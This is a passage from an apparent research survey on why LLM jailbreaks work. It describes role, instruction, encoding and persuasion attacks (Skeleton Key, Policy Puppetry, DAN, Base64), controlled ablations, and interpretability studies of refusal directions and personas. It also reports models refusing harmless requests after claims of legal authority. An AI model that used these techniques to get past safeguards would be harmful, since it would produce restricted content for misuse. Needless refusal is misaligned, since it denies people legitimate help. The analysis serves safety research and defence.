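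Microsoft gave the clearest account of its response among the companies discussed here. It told the affected vendors before publishing, updated the software behind its Copilot assistants, and used a filter called Prompt Shields to detect the attack on models it hosts. It also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its tool for testing AI systems, so that other developers could try the attack on their own products.

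### Policy Puppetry

By 2025, vendors were training models to prioritize system messages over users' instructions. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI systems, announced an attack that they said could get around this training. The attack, Policy Puppetry, makes the user's message resemble a configuration file to try to make the model treat it as a set of rules. The exact file format does not matter as long as the model treats the text as policy.

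The disguise is a form of instruction manipulation, but the full attack also places the request in a fictional scene and sometimes alters its spelling. McCauley and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so their results do not show how much the policy format contributed. They shortened the prompt to about 200 tokens, less than half the average length of the DAN prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, and reported that it still transferred fairly well.

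HiddenLayer's results table marks the attack as effective on all 21 models and products listed, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, it was effective "with minor adjustments". These three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. McCauley and colleagues thought such models were slightly more resistant, although DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, needed no adjustment.

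The published adjustments for o1 and Gemini 2.5 included more elaborate excuses and more heavily disguised wording, which had to fit each request. On those models, the attack was more like a pattern that an attacker adapts than a fixed prompt. The claim that one prompt works on every major model therefore holds for at most 18 of the 21.

The table has no success rates, and the team did not explain in the post how many requests it tried, how often it repeated them or how it judged the answers. Even quite a weak attack could get a "yes" in such a table. A prompt that works on only one attempt in ten has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Policy Puppetry may have been much better than the community prompts that Gasmi and colleagues tested in the same year, but the table does not show by how much.

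HiddenLayer also claimed that a variant of the attack got some models, but not the more advanced reasoning models, to reveal their system messages. It said another version, written for a specific target, made a demonstration health chatbot give medical advice that its system message prohibited. By Damianakis and Psounis's definitions, the chatbot result is an injection rather than a jailbreak.

McCauley and colleagues argued that the weakness would be hard to patch because it came from how developers train models on policies and instructions. They also concluded that models cannot police themselves and need outside monitoring, which HiddenLayer sells. Tests on one set of model versions cannot establish either point. Even if a vendor cannot remove the weakness, it might still block this family of prompts with a classifier, as OpenAI seems to have done with many older jailbreaks in November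 2023. The post does not describe how any of the eight providers responded.

The trade publication SecurityWeek repeated HiddenLayer's results, so its coverage is not independent confirmation. HiddenLayer published working templates, which made independent testing easy but also made the templates available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

### A technique withheld in July 2026

In July 2026, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that worked on all leading models, but withheld it. Taken literally, the claim is about transfer between models and leaves open how many kinds of request the technique covers.

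Outsiders cannot confirm or refute the claim while the technique remains secret. A screenshot or live demonstration could show that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not how many attempts had failed first, whether the model would have answered the same request asked plainly, or whether the attacker had rewritten the prompt for each model. Only an expert could tell whether a dangerous-looking answer was correct.

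Earlier attacks make the claim plausible, since Microsoft and HiddenLayer each reported a method that worked on models from most of the major developers. But they tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results cannot show whether a different technique worked on the models and classifiers of July 2026.

Researchers have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, especially before vendors have had time to respond, but they can still publish a test of it. Shah and colleagues withheld their prompts but reported their categories, baselines, number of answers and the judge's error rate, so readers can find the weaknesses in the experiment.

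An independent evaluator could test a secret technique in a similar way. The researcher would first commit to one prompt. The evaluator would then choose new requests at random from an agreed range of forbidden topics and try each once. If the prompt worked on no more than 95% of requests in that range, it would have less than a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of succeeding on 60 in a row. The evaluator could publish the result, along with the model versions and the baseline rate, without revealing the prompt.

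## Why role and instruction manipulation works: hypotheses and controlled tests

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work, and later researchers still start from them. The first, competing objectives, is that a jailbreak sets the model's training to follow instructions and continue text against its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover.

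### Competing objectives

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These rarely conflict in ordinary use, but Wei and colleagues' simplest attack makes them conflict by telling the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. They think the model writes the phrase because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. They think it then answers the request because a refusal hardly ever follows such a phrase in the text it learned from. Zou and colleagues used machine-generated suffixes to elicit the same kind of opening.

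Another of their attacks forbids the usual wording of a refusal. Following this instruction makes the model less likely to begin with the words of a refusal and more likely to begin with those of an answer. Once it has begun an answer, it is unlikely to switch to a refusal.

Role manipulation can start the same process without mentioning refusals. In the earlier magician example, playing an old teacher is a harmless request, so the model takes the part. It then has to continue a scene in which a teacher is about to explain a trick, and in most such scenes the teacher does explain it. Wei and colleagues interpret DAN this way. Its long list of instructions exploits the model's training to follow instructions, and its rule that each answer must start with the character's name makes the model begin differently from an ordinary refusal.

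When a user claims that a rule has changed, for example that the ban on explaining tricks has ended, the model can answer the question and still appear to be following instructions. Believing what users say about their situation is the right choice in most conversations. Microsoft's Skeleton Key also asked for a warning before each answer, which may further reduce the conflict between being cautious and answering, because the model can do both.

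### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model may learn to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without training on any examples of refusals to Base64 requests. If the user encodes the question about sawing a person in half, the message doesn't need a role or a new rule, because the model can read the question in a form that its safety training probably didn't cover.

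This hypothesis predicts that a model will be vulnerable only to codes it can read. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly could not follow requests in Base64, while GPT-4 could and answered some that it should have refused. Their best persona prompt, in contrast, succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 (97% of requests) than on GPT-4 (75%).

The hypotheses do not match the attack families exactly. The Base64 attack worked best when the model also had to answer in Base64, and Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that how an answer begins affects whether the model refuses. An encoding attack can therefore benefit from the same effect as an attack that makes the model begin its answer agreeably.

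### Changing one instruction at a time

To test competing objectives, Wei and colleagues changed only the part of each attack meant to create the conflict. They replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, and they inverted the rules against refusing so that the model was free to apologise and decline. They tried each version on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with the same 32 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand.

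| Instruction added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 of 32 |
| Begin with an agreeable phrase | 7 of 32 (22%) | 0 of 32 |
| Begin with a neutral greeting | 2 of 32 (6%) | 0 of 32 |
| Avoid the usual wording of a refusal | 8 of 32 (25%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| The same rules, inverted | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

On GPT-4, both changes removed most of the effect. Whether extra instructions get past a refusal therefore depends on what they ask for. The evidence is stronger for the rules than for the opening phrase. All eight requests that succeeded under the original rules failed under the inverted ones. If the two versions were equally effective, chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 128 times (2 × 0.5⁸). The opening phrase succeeded on only five more requests than the greeting. Even if it also succeeded on both requests that worked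 with the greeting, chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 16 times (2 × 0.5⁵).

The inverted rules may also have encouraged refusals, which would exaggerate the gap. But this can't explain much of it, because GPT-4 answered only one request when there were no added rules.

Neither the agreeable phrase nor any of the persona prompts ever worked on Claude, which refused even a harmless control question under the persona prompts. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude was still vulnerable to the rules against refusing, which suggests that this training protected it against a familiar kind of prompt without removing the underlying conflict.

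These tests can't show that competing objectives is the right explanation. Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's weights or training data, and they described their confirmation as indirect. Their results also fit a simpler account, a form of mismatched generalisation in which safety training contained few examples of requests with rules about wording, so the model had not learned to refuse them reliably. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* adds a third possible cause, a lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful request that safety training covered with too few examples. It concludes that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the safety training and see which attacks stopped working.

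### Taking role-play prompts apart

A typical persona prompt contains a character, a scene and a set of rules, and its overall success rate does not show which of them matters. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into three parts: the persona, the scenario, and a closing block with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations without disguising the harmful request. The table shows the share of requests the models complied with, averaged over the four prompts, two sets of harmful requests and three small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

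| Parts included | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.6% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Rules and task | 26.4% |
| Scenario, rules and task | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

If the parts acted independently, their separate effects would add up to a rate of about 35.5%. The actual rate was more than twice that. The rules and task had the largest effect alone, adding 12.5 percentage points, and they added 46.5 points inside a scenario. The persona mattered least in these prompts, adding 3.7 points to a bare request and 14.4 to the other two parts combined. Yu and colleagues' edits to a popular prompt had also shown how much a ban on refusing could matter.

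The result fits the competing objectives hypothesis well. Rules about how to answer make more sense within a scene, and together they make an answer look both obedient and natural. The requests were in plain English, so an unfamiliar code can't explain why the models failed to refuse. Measurements inside the models also suggest that they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that pushing a Llama model's internal state towards a compliant persona cut its refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. In the experiment, however, each part was a fixed block of text, and the closing block combined several kinds of instruction, so the result does not show which kind caused the effect.

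A smaller experiment tested more directly whether defences that hold against single techniques fail against a combination. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They combined an educational comparison of good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own answer. In their main result, the success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%.

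Those percentages come from counting categories. The team prepared ten requests in each of seven areas, such as malware and fraud, but the published comparison gives only the number of areas in which an attack succeeded:

| Techniques combined | Successful areas |
|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 of 7 |
| Comparison and persona | 2 of 7 |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 of 7 |
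| All three | 5 of 7 |

Shida and colleagues say the model resists each technique individually, but the comparison is the only one they reported testing alone. The self-rating demand might have succeeded in several areas on its own. Adding the persona to the best pair did not improve the results. They also did not report how often the requests succeeded when asked plainly.

They argue that several simultaneous tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, and they present the result as support for mismatched generalisation. They did not measure the supposed overload, for example by adding an equally demanding task unrelated to safety. The educational excuse also counts as competing objectives under their own definition. Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of parts, which gives much better evidence that parts with little effect separately can work together, although their models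 were also small.

### Social pressure

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the tactics that make people agree to requests also work on language models. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug, with and without persuasion based on seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

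*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more rigorous version of the experiment with three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances, which they chose because the models had neither always refused nor always complied in a pilot test. For each of the seven principles, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. They ran every combination 500 times, for 126,000 conversations (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500).

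| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert makes the request | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has made an effort to help first | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
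| Social proof | Other people do the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family member makes the request | 23% | 45% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The percentages include partial answers, which named ingredients but left out details such as quantities and temperatures, so they don't show how often the models gave usable instructions. A language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated fairly well with those of two human raters (ρ ≈ 0.73).

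Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% on the same models and substances, a wider spread than the effect of any one principle. Several controls already told the model that it was a chemistry student, so they included role manipulation too. In the published examples, the control for commitment is the question asked plainly, and it had a compliance rate of 47%. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower rates than that. The experiment shows that changing a stranger into an expert within a particular scene made compliance more likely, but not that adding the whole scene worked better than asking directly.

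*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Jordan tested nine models on a different sales tactic, which is to make an excessive request, get a refusal, and then ask for something smaller. The two controls were asking for the smaller thing directly and asking for it after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, including the three in the Wharton experiment, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. If that had been the only control, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

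Compared with asking directly, the tactic raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5, and it also rose on three other Anthropic models. It fell from 58.8% to 43.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also fell on Claude Haiku 4.5, so which company made the model does not fully explain the difference.

The smaller requests were mild, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. When Jordan tried the tactic on requests from public safety benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. What the user asked for mattered more than the tactic. Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan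 rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead, the models answered 263 of them every time.

Jordan's explanation is that a model tends to stay consistent with its own previous turn. This would also explain why commitment worked so well in the Wharton experiment, since a model that has just given one set of instructions can go on to give another. An agreeable opening has a similar effect within a single answer. The Wharton team suggests more broadly that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human feedback then rewards cooperative answers. Neither explanation assumes that the model feels pressure.

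Persuasion may reduce compliance when a model recognises it. Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance plummeted when newer models detected a tactic (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). They had to make some prompts subtler, for example by hiding the time limit among routine technical details. The 2026 success rates therefore apply to wording adapted to these models, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the seven principles.

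### When a claim of authority backfires

The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs often got help by claiming to have permission. Controlled tests show that such claims can also make a model more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests on topics such as violence and crime, then repeated them with an introduction in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court.

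Both claims increased refusals on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, and the supreme court claim usually had the larger effect. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without a claim, and adding one made little difference. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after an explicit statement that the usual restrictions did not apply.

The effect varied by language and material. In French, the supreme court claim raised Apertus's refusal rate on violent topics from 2% to 32%, but in German only from 1% to 2%. Kucherenko and colleagues also tested paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. With the claim, Llama's refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma refused almost none either way.

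Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar cybersecurity finding from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), that explicit authorisation made models refuse defenders more often. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B refused to help write a password-guessing tool for a security competition, but gave a complete answer after the researchers removed the references to a competition and to training a team.

These experiments used harmless requests or requests from defenders, so they do not measure how well a claim of authority works as a jailbreak. They rule out a simple version of the competing objectives hypothesis, in which any claim of authority makes a model more likely to comply. The same words can act as a reason to help or as a sign that the topic is sensitive. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that their requests were already close to being refused and that adding the claim was enough to trigger a refusal.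 The attackers in the Talos logs used coding agents, often during a technical task, where a statement about permission may look like an ordinary part of the job. None of these experiments compares the two settings directly.

### Would a larger model solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone cannot remove competing objectives, because the conflict is in what developers train the model to do. Their example was InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method they believed GPT-4's was based on. Its training rewarded answers that people preferred, but penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

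A little algebra shows what this does and does not imply. Leave out the text-prediction term, and let *P*₀(*y*|*x*) be the earlier model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty for change. The ideal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

*P*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

The odds of refusing rather than answering are therefore the earlier model's odds multiplied by exp(*g*/β), where *g* is the extra reward for refusing. If *g* is ten times β, the multiplier is about 22,000. A trained model would then refuse a plain request about 22,000 times for each answer, if the earlier model was equally likely to refuse or answer it. A persona that makes refusal a thousand times less likely, relative to answering, reduces this to about 22 refusals for each answer, so roughly one attempt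 in 23 succeeds.

Model size does not appear in the formula, which supports Wei and colleagues' point. Under the same formula, though, the conflict need not end in failure, because developers can increase the reward for refusing or weaken the penalty for change, at some risk to the model's other behaviour. The reward also has to be right for the jailbreak prompt itself, and a reward model that was not trained on such prompts may score responses to them inaccurately. The two hypotheses are hard to separate in practice, because poor coverage in safety training can leave the conflict unresolved.

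The experimental evidence on scale is indirect. GPT-4 resisted the best persona prompt better than GPT-3.5, but it had also received more safety training. Persuasion had a smaller effect on the newer models in the 2026 Wharton experiment than on GPT-4o mini, but the requests were different and harder. Jordan found no link between a model's capability and how it responded when a larger request was followed by a smaller one. None of these studies varied a model's size while keeping its training the same. Wei and colleagues' argument about mismatched generalisation has more direct support, since GPT-4's ability to read Base64 made it vulnerable to an attack that GPT-3.5 could not decode.

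One reply to the argument is that developers can change the objective by training a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. The model would then ignore a user's claim that the operator's rules have ended, and following instructions would support refusal instead of competing with it.

This reply is stronger against instruction manipulation than against role manipulation. A request for a story, a character or a cheerful first sentence usually breaks no higher-ranked rule, so the ranking gives the model no reason to reject it. Shida and colleagues make a related objection, that the ranking deals with contradictory instructions but not with several compatible ones that together distract from safety. Their experiment is too small to settle this. The model must also learn to recognise who wrote each instruction, even when the prompt disguises this, as in Policy Puppetry. If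 training covers too few disguises, the ranking will also suffer from mismatched generalisation.

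## What measurements inside models show

Comparing prompts with answers can show that a jailbreak works, but not whether it disguised the harm in a request or weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record and change what it computes between the prompt and the answer.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them, and each layer updates the list in turn. A direction is a pattern in the activations, written as a list of the same length.

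The usual way to find a direction is to compare two groups of prompts. If *h*(*x*) is the activation for prompt *x*, the difference of means is

*r* = (average of *h*(*x*) over harmful requests) − (average of *h*(*x*) over harmless requests).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 5), which average (5, 5). Two harmless requests give (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 1). The direction *r* is then (3, 4).

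Steering means changing activations while the model runs. Adding *r* to the harmless request at (1, 1) moves it to (4, 5), where one of the harmful requests was. To remove the pattern instead, researchers divide *r* by its length, here 5, to get *u* = (0.6, 0.8), and then compute

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*.

For the harmful request at (4, 5), *u* · *h* is 6.4, so the result is (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). The harmless request at (1, 1) ends up at the same point, so later layers receive the same input for both.

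A direction found by comparing harmful and harmless requests might represent harm rather than refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formulas but compares prompts that a model refused with prompts it did not.

A pattern that appears before refusals could be a side effect of something else. The evidence that refusal depends on the pattern is much stronger if removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. Removing or adding a pattern requires access to the model's internals, so most of these experiments use open-weight models, many of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

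### From one refusal direction to several signals

The best-known result of this kind is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At every layer of each model, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones, then kept the direction that worked best on a separate set. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

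However, the effect depended on the system message. On a second benchmark, permanently removing the direction gave Llama 2 70B an attack success rate of 62.9% without its default system message but 4.4% with it. Further tests suggested that the safety wording in that message did not fully explain the difference. Arditi and colleagues described their work as proof that such a direction exists, and acknowledged that the direction might represent harm or danger.

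Later papers found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested had sets of up to five independent directions, any mixture of which could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety reasons and those because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more in general.

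Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a different correction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this by suppressing refusal whether or not the harmfulness signal is present.

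Each account makes a different prediction about role manipulation:

| Account | What a successful role prompt should do |
|---|---|
| One refusal direction | Lower the refusal signal, so that restoring it brings the refusal back |
| Several refusal directions | Lower several signals, so that restoring one may not be enough |
| Separate harmfulness and refusal | Lower refusal while harmfulness stays high, or lower both by making the request seem harmless |

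The competing-objectives explanation fits best when the refusal signal falls but the harmfulness signal stays high, because the model still represents the request as harmful but another objective outweighs this. A persuasive fiction or claim of permission might instead lead the model to represent the request as harmless.

*Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that most of the effective types of jailbreak substantially reduced the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Larger reductions did not clearly correspond to higher success rates, and the paper describes its evidence as correlational.

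### Personas and the assistant axis

The measurements most relevant to role manipulation track the character a model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles each. They recorded each model's activations while it answered 240 questions in each role, then averaged the activations by role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's ordinary assistant persona. Reviewers and consultants were among the most similar to it, and bards and ghosts were among the least.

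The team then defined the assistant axis as the difference between the ordinary assistant's mean activations and the average for all the roles. A model's score along this axis indicates how far it has moved from its usual persona.

To test whether this affects jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 persona prompts from Shah and colleagues' dataset. The prompts got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common, and the models usually still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when an eco-extremist persona was asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested organising a boycott. Unlike restoring a refusal direction, this steering can stop harmful answers without making the model refuse.

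Lu and colleagues also tried changing activations only when the model strayed too far. If *v* is the assistant axis and τ is the lowest score allowed, each activation becomes

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

If *v* has length 1, τ is 5 and the score is 2, the method adds 3*v* and raises the score to 5. A score already above 5 stays the same. On Qwen and Llama, the method cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using those same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

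This is causal evidence that persona prompts work partly by moving a model away from its assistant persona. It fits the 2026 result that steering a Llama model towards a compliant persona almost eliminated its refusals. But distance from the assistant persona only partly explains harmful answers. In another test, Qwen first played a role while answering an unrelated question, then received a harmful one. Its distance from the assistant persona after the first answer was only moderately correlated with how often it then gave harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

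The axis also appears in models that have only been pretrained, where it separates helpful human characters, such as consultants, from others. Lu and colleagues concluded that later training moves a model towards one region of a space of characters but ties it there only loosely. This supports the part of the competing objectives hypothesis about continuing a scene, since a model can still voice other characters after learning to be an assistant.

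Drift away from the assistant persona probably doesn't explain the claims of permission in Cisco Talos's logs. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to that persona during coding tasks and drifted mainly during emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. An attacker who claims to own a server is usually still asking for coding help.

### Mistaking who is speaking

Some instruction manipulation depends on the model treating the user's text as coming from a more trusted source. A chat system labels each piece of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a software tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep these sources separate internally.

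Researchers put identical passages of web text inside the markers for five sources, including the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's activations. Because the wording was the same each time, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

In real conversations, the probe responded strongly to style. In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, it gave text written like the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's. In a larger test on four models, text written like a user's message scored 76% to 88% as user text even when marked as the output of a tool.

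To test whether this matters for jailbreaks, Ye and colleagues added text resembling the model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the text to remove its distinctive style but keep its argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models did not check them closely. Across both versions, the success rate was 9% for attempts with the lowest probe scores and 90% for those with the highest.

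That last comparison partly repeats the difference between the two versions, because the reworded text scored much lower on the probe. A second experiment gives better evidence that the scores are informative. The team hid the same file-stealing command in web pages, surrounded by different text, and tried 1,000 times to get an AI agent to obey it. Success rose from 2% where the command looked least like a user's message inside the model to 70% where it looked most like one. The relationship held after the team controlled for the source that the surrounding text claimed. They changed the prompts rather than the activations, so the results do not prove that the internal confusion caused the successes.

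The work may help explain Policy Puppetry, in which a user's message imitates a configuration file, although Ye and colleagues did not test that attack. It is less useful for explaining ordinary persona prompts, because a model can correctly identify a request to play a pirate as coming from the user and still follow it.

Other researchers have tried the same kind of probe as a detector of prompt injection on a Qwen and a Gemma model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those scores are too low for the probe to be a reliable detector on its own.

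### Shared representations and transfer

If jailbreaks exploit patterns inside a model, they should transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. They scored each answer out of 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on one model was its average score, and it succeeded on another model if the best of the ten answers scored at least 0.5.

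The researchers compared two models by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Across the 380 pairings, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on a very similar one. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

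They then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. To preserve the imitating model's safety training, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests. In one pair, the overlap score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the number of neighbours the models shared for each prompt rose from about 44 in 100 to about 59. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

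This supports Zou and colleagues' suggestion that their suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, not only gaps in safety training. Their results do not separate the two explanations, since models that represent text similarly may also have similar gaps in safety training. The imitation training also changed how the models answered, so it did not isolate the effect of their internal similarity.

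The method needs both models' activations, so it can't be used on closed models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared the text of the models' answers instead, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They could predict a new model's vulnerability from the vulnerability of models that answered similarly.

### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activity

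If jailbreak prompts produce recognisable activations, a defender could detect those activations before the model answers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) tested this on eight open-weight models, using jailbreak prompts that mostly relied on personas or false rules. Kadali and Papalexakis compressed each layer's activations into 20 features and trained a classifier to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The classifier separated them well on every model, even in early layers.

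But three of the eight models had only been pretrained and had never learned to refuse, so the difference in their activations cannot come from a jailbreak overcoming safety training. It more likely shows that jailbreak prompts are unusual text, which is useful for detection but does not explain why the prompts work.

The researchers also used the classifier to disrupt jailbreaks. They ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed and skipped any layer where the classifier gave at least a 70% probability of a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 failed to produce a harmful answer, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal answer. Skipping only parts of the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks.

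These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The paper counted a garbled answer to a jailbreak as a success for the defence, and it does not report how many of the 100 prompts produced harmful answers without the intervention. The training and test jailbreaks came from related collections, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would handle new kinds of attack. Most of the 22 prompts that still worked were persona prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of their influence remains when the model skips a few layers.

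### Refusal-escape directions

In a more theoretical paper, *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask whether a harmful prompt can always be changed in some way that makes a model more willing to answer without altering the harmful meaning. They call such changes refusal-escape directions. In a simplified case with two numbers, suppose the first represents harmful meaning and the change that most encourages an answer is (−3, 4). The −3 makes the request less harmful, so setting it to zero leaves the escape direction, (0, 4).

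Chen and colleagues studied five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five automated attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of a refused request and a jailbreak version that worked, 2,500 in all. They added blank positions to make the prompts in each pair the same length, then moved gradually from the numbers representing one prompt to those representing the other. Many attacks succeeded within the first 5% of the path. Nearly all of the measured shift from refusing to answering lay along the escape direction. The most consistent contribution came from influences on the answer that bypassed harmful meaning. The researchers relate these influences to competing objectives.

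Part of this result follows from their definitions. They assumed that everything in the original request that affected the model's choice was harmful meaning, so any influence from an added position counted as an escape. Jailbreaks usually add a lot of text. The experiment would be stronger with an independent measure of harmful meaning, such as Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction.

The paper also proves that a model cannot remove every escape direction and still answer harmless requests as intended, if the two goals require different behaviour from the same layers. The proof covers only complete removal and sets no lower limit on the weakness that remains.

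### Comparing role and encoding attacks

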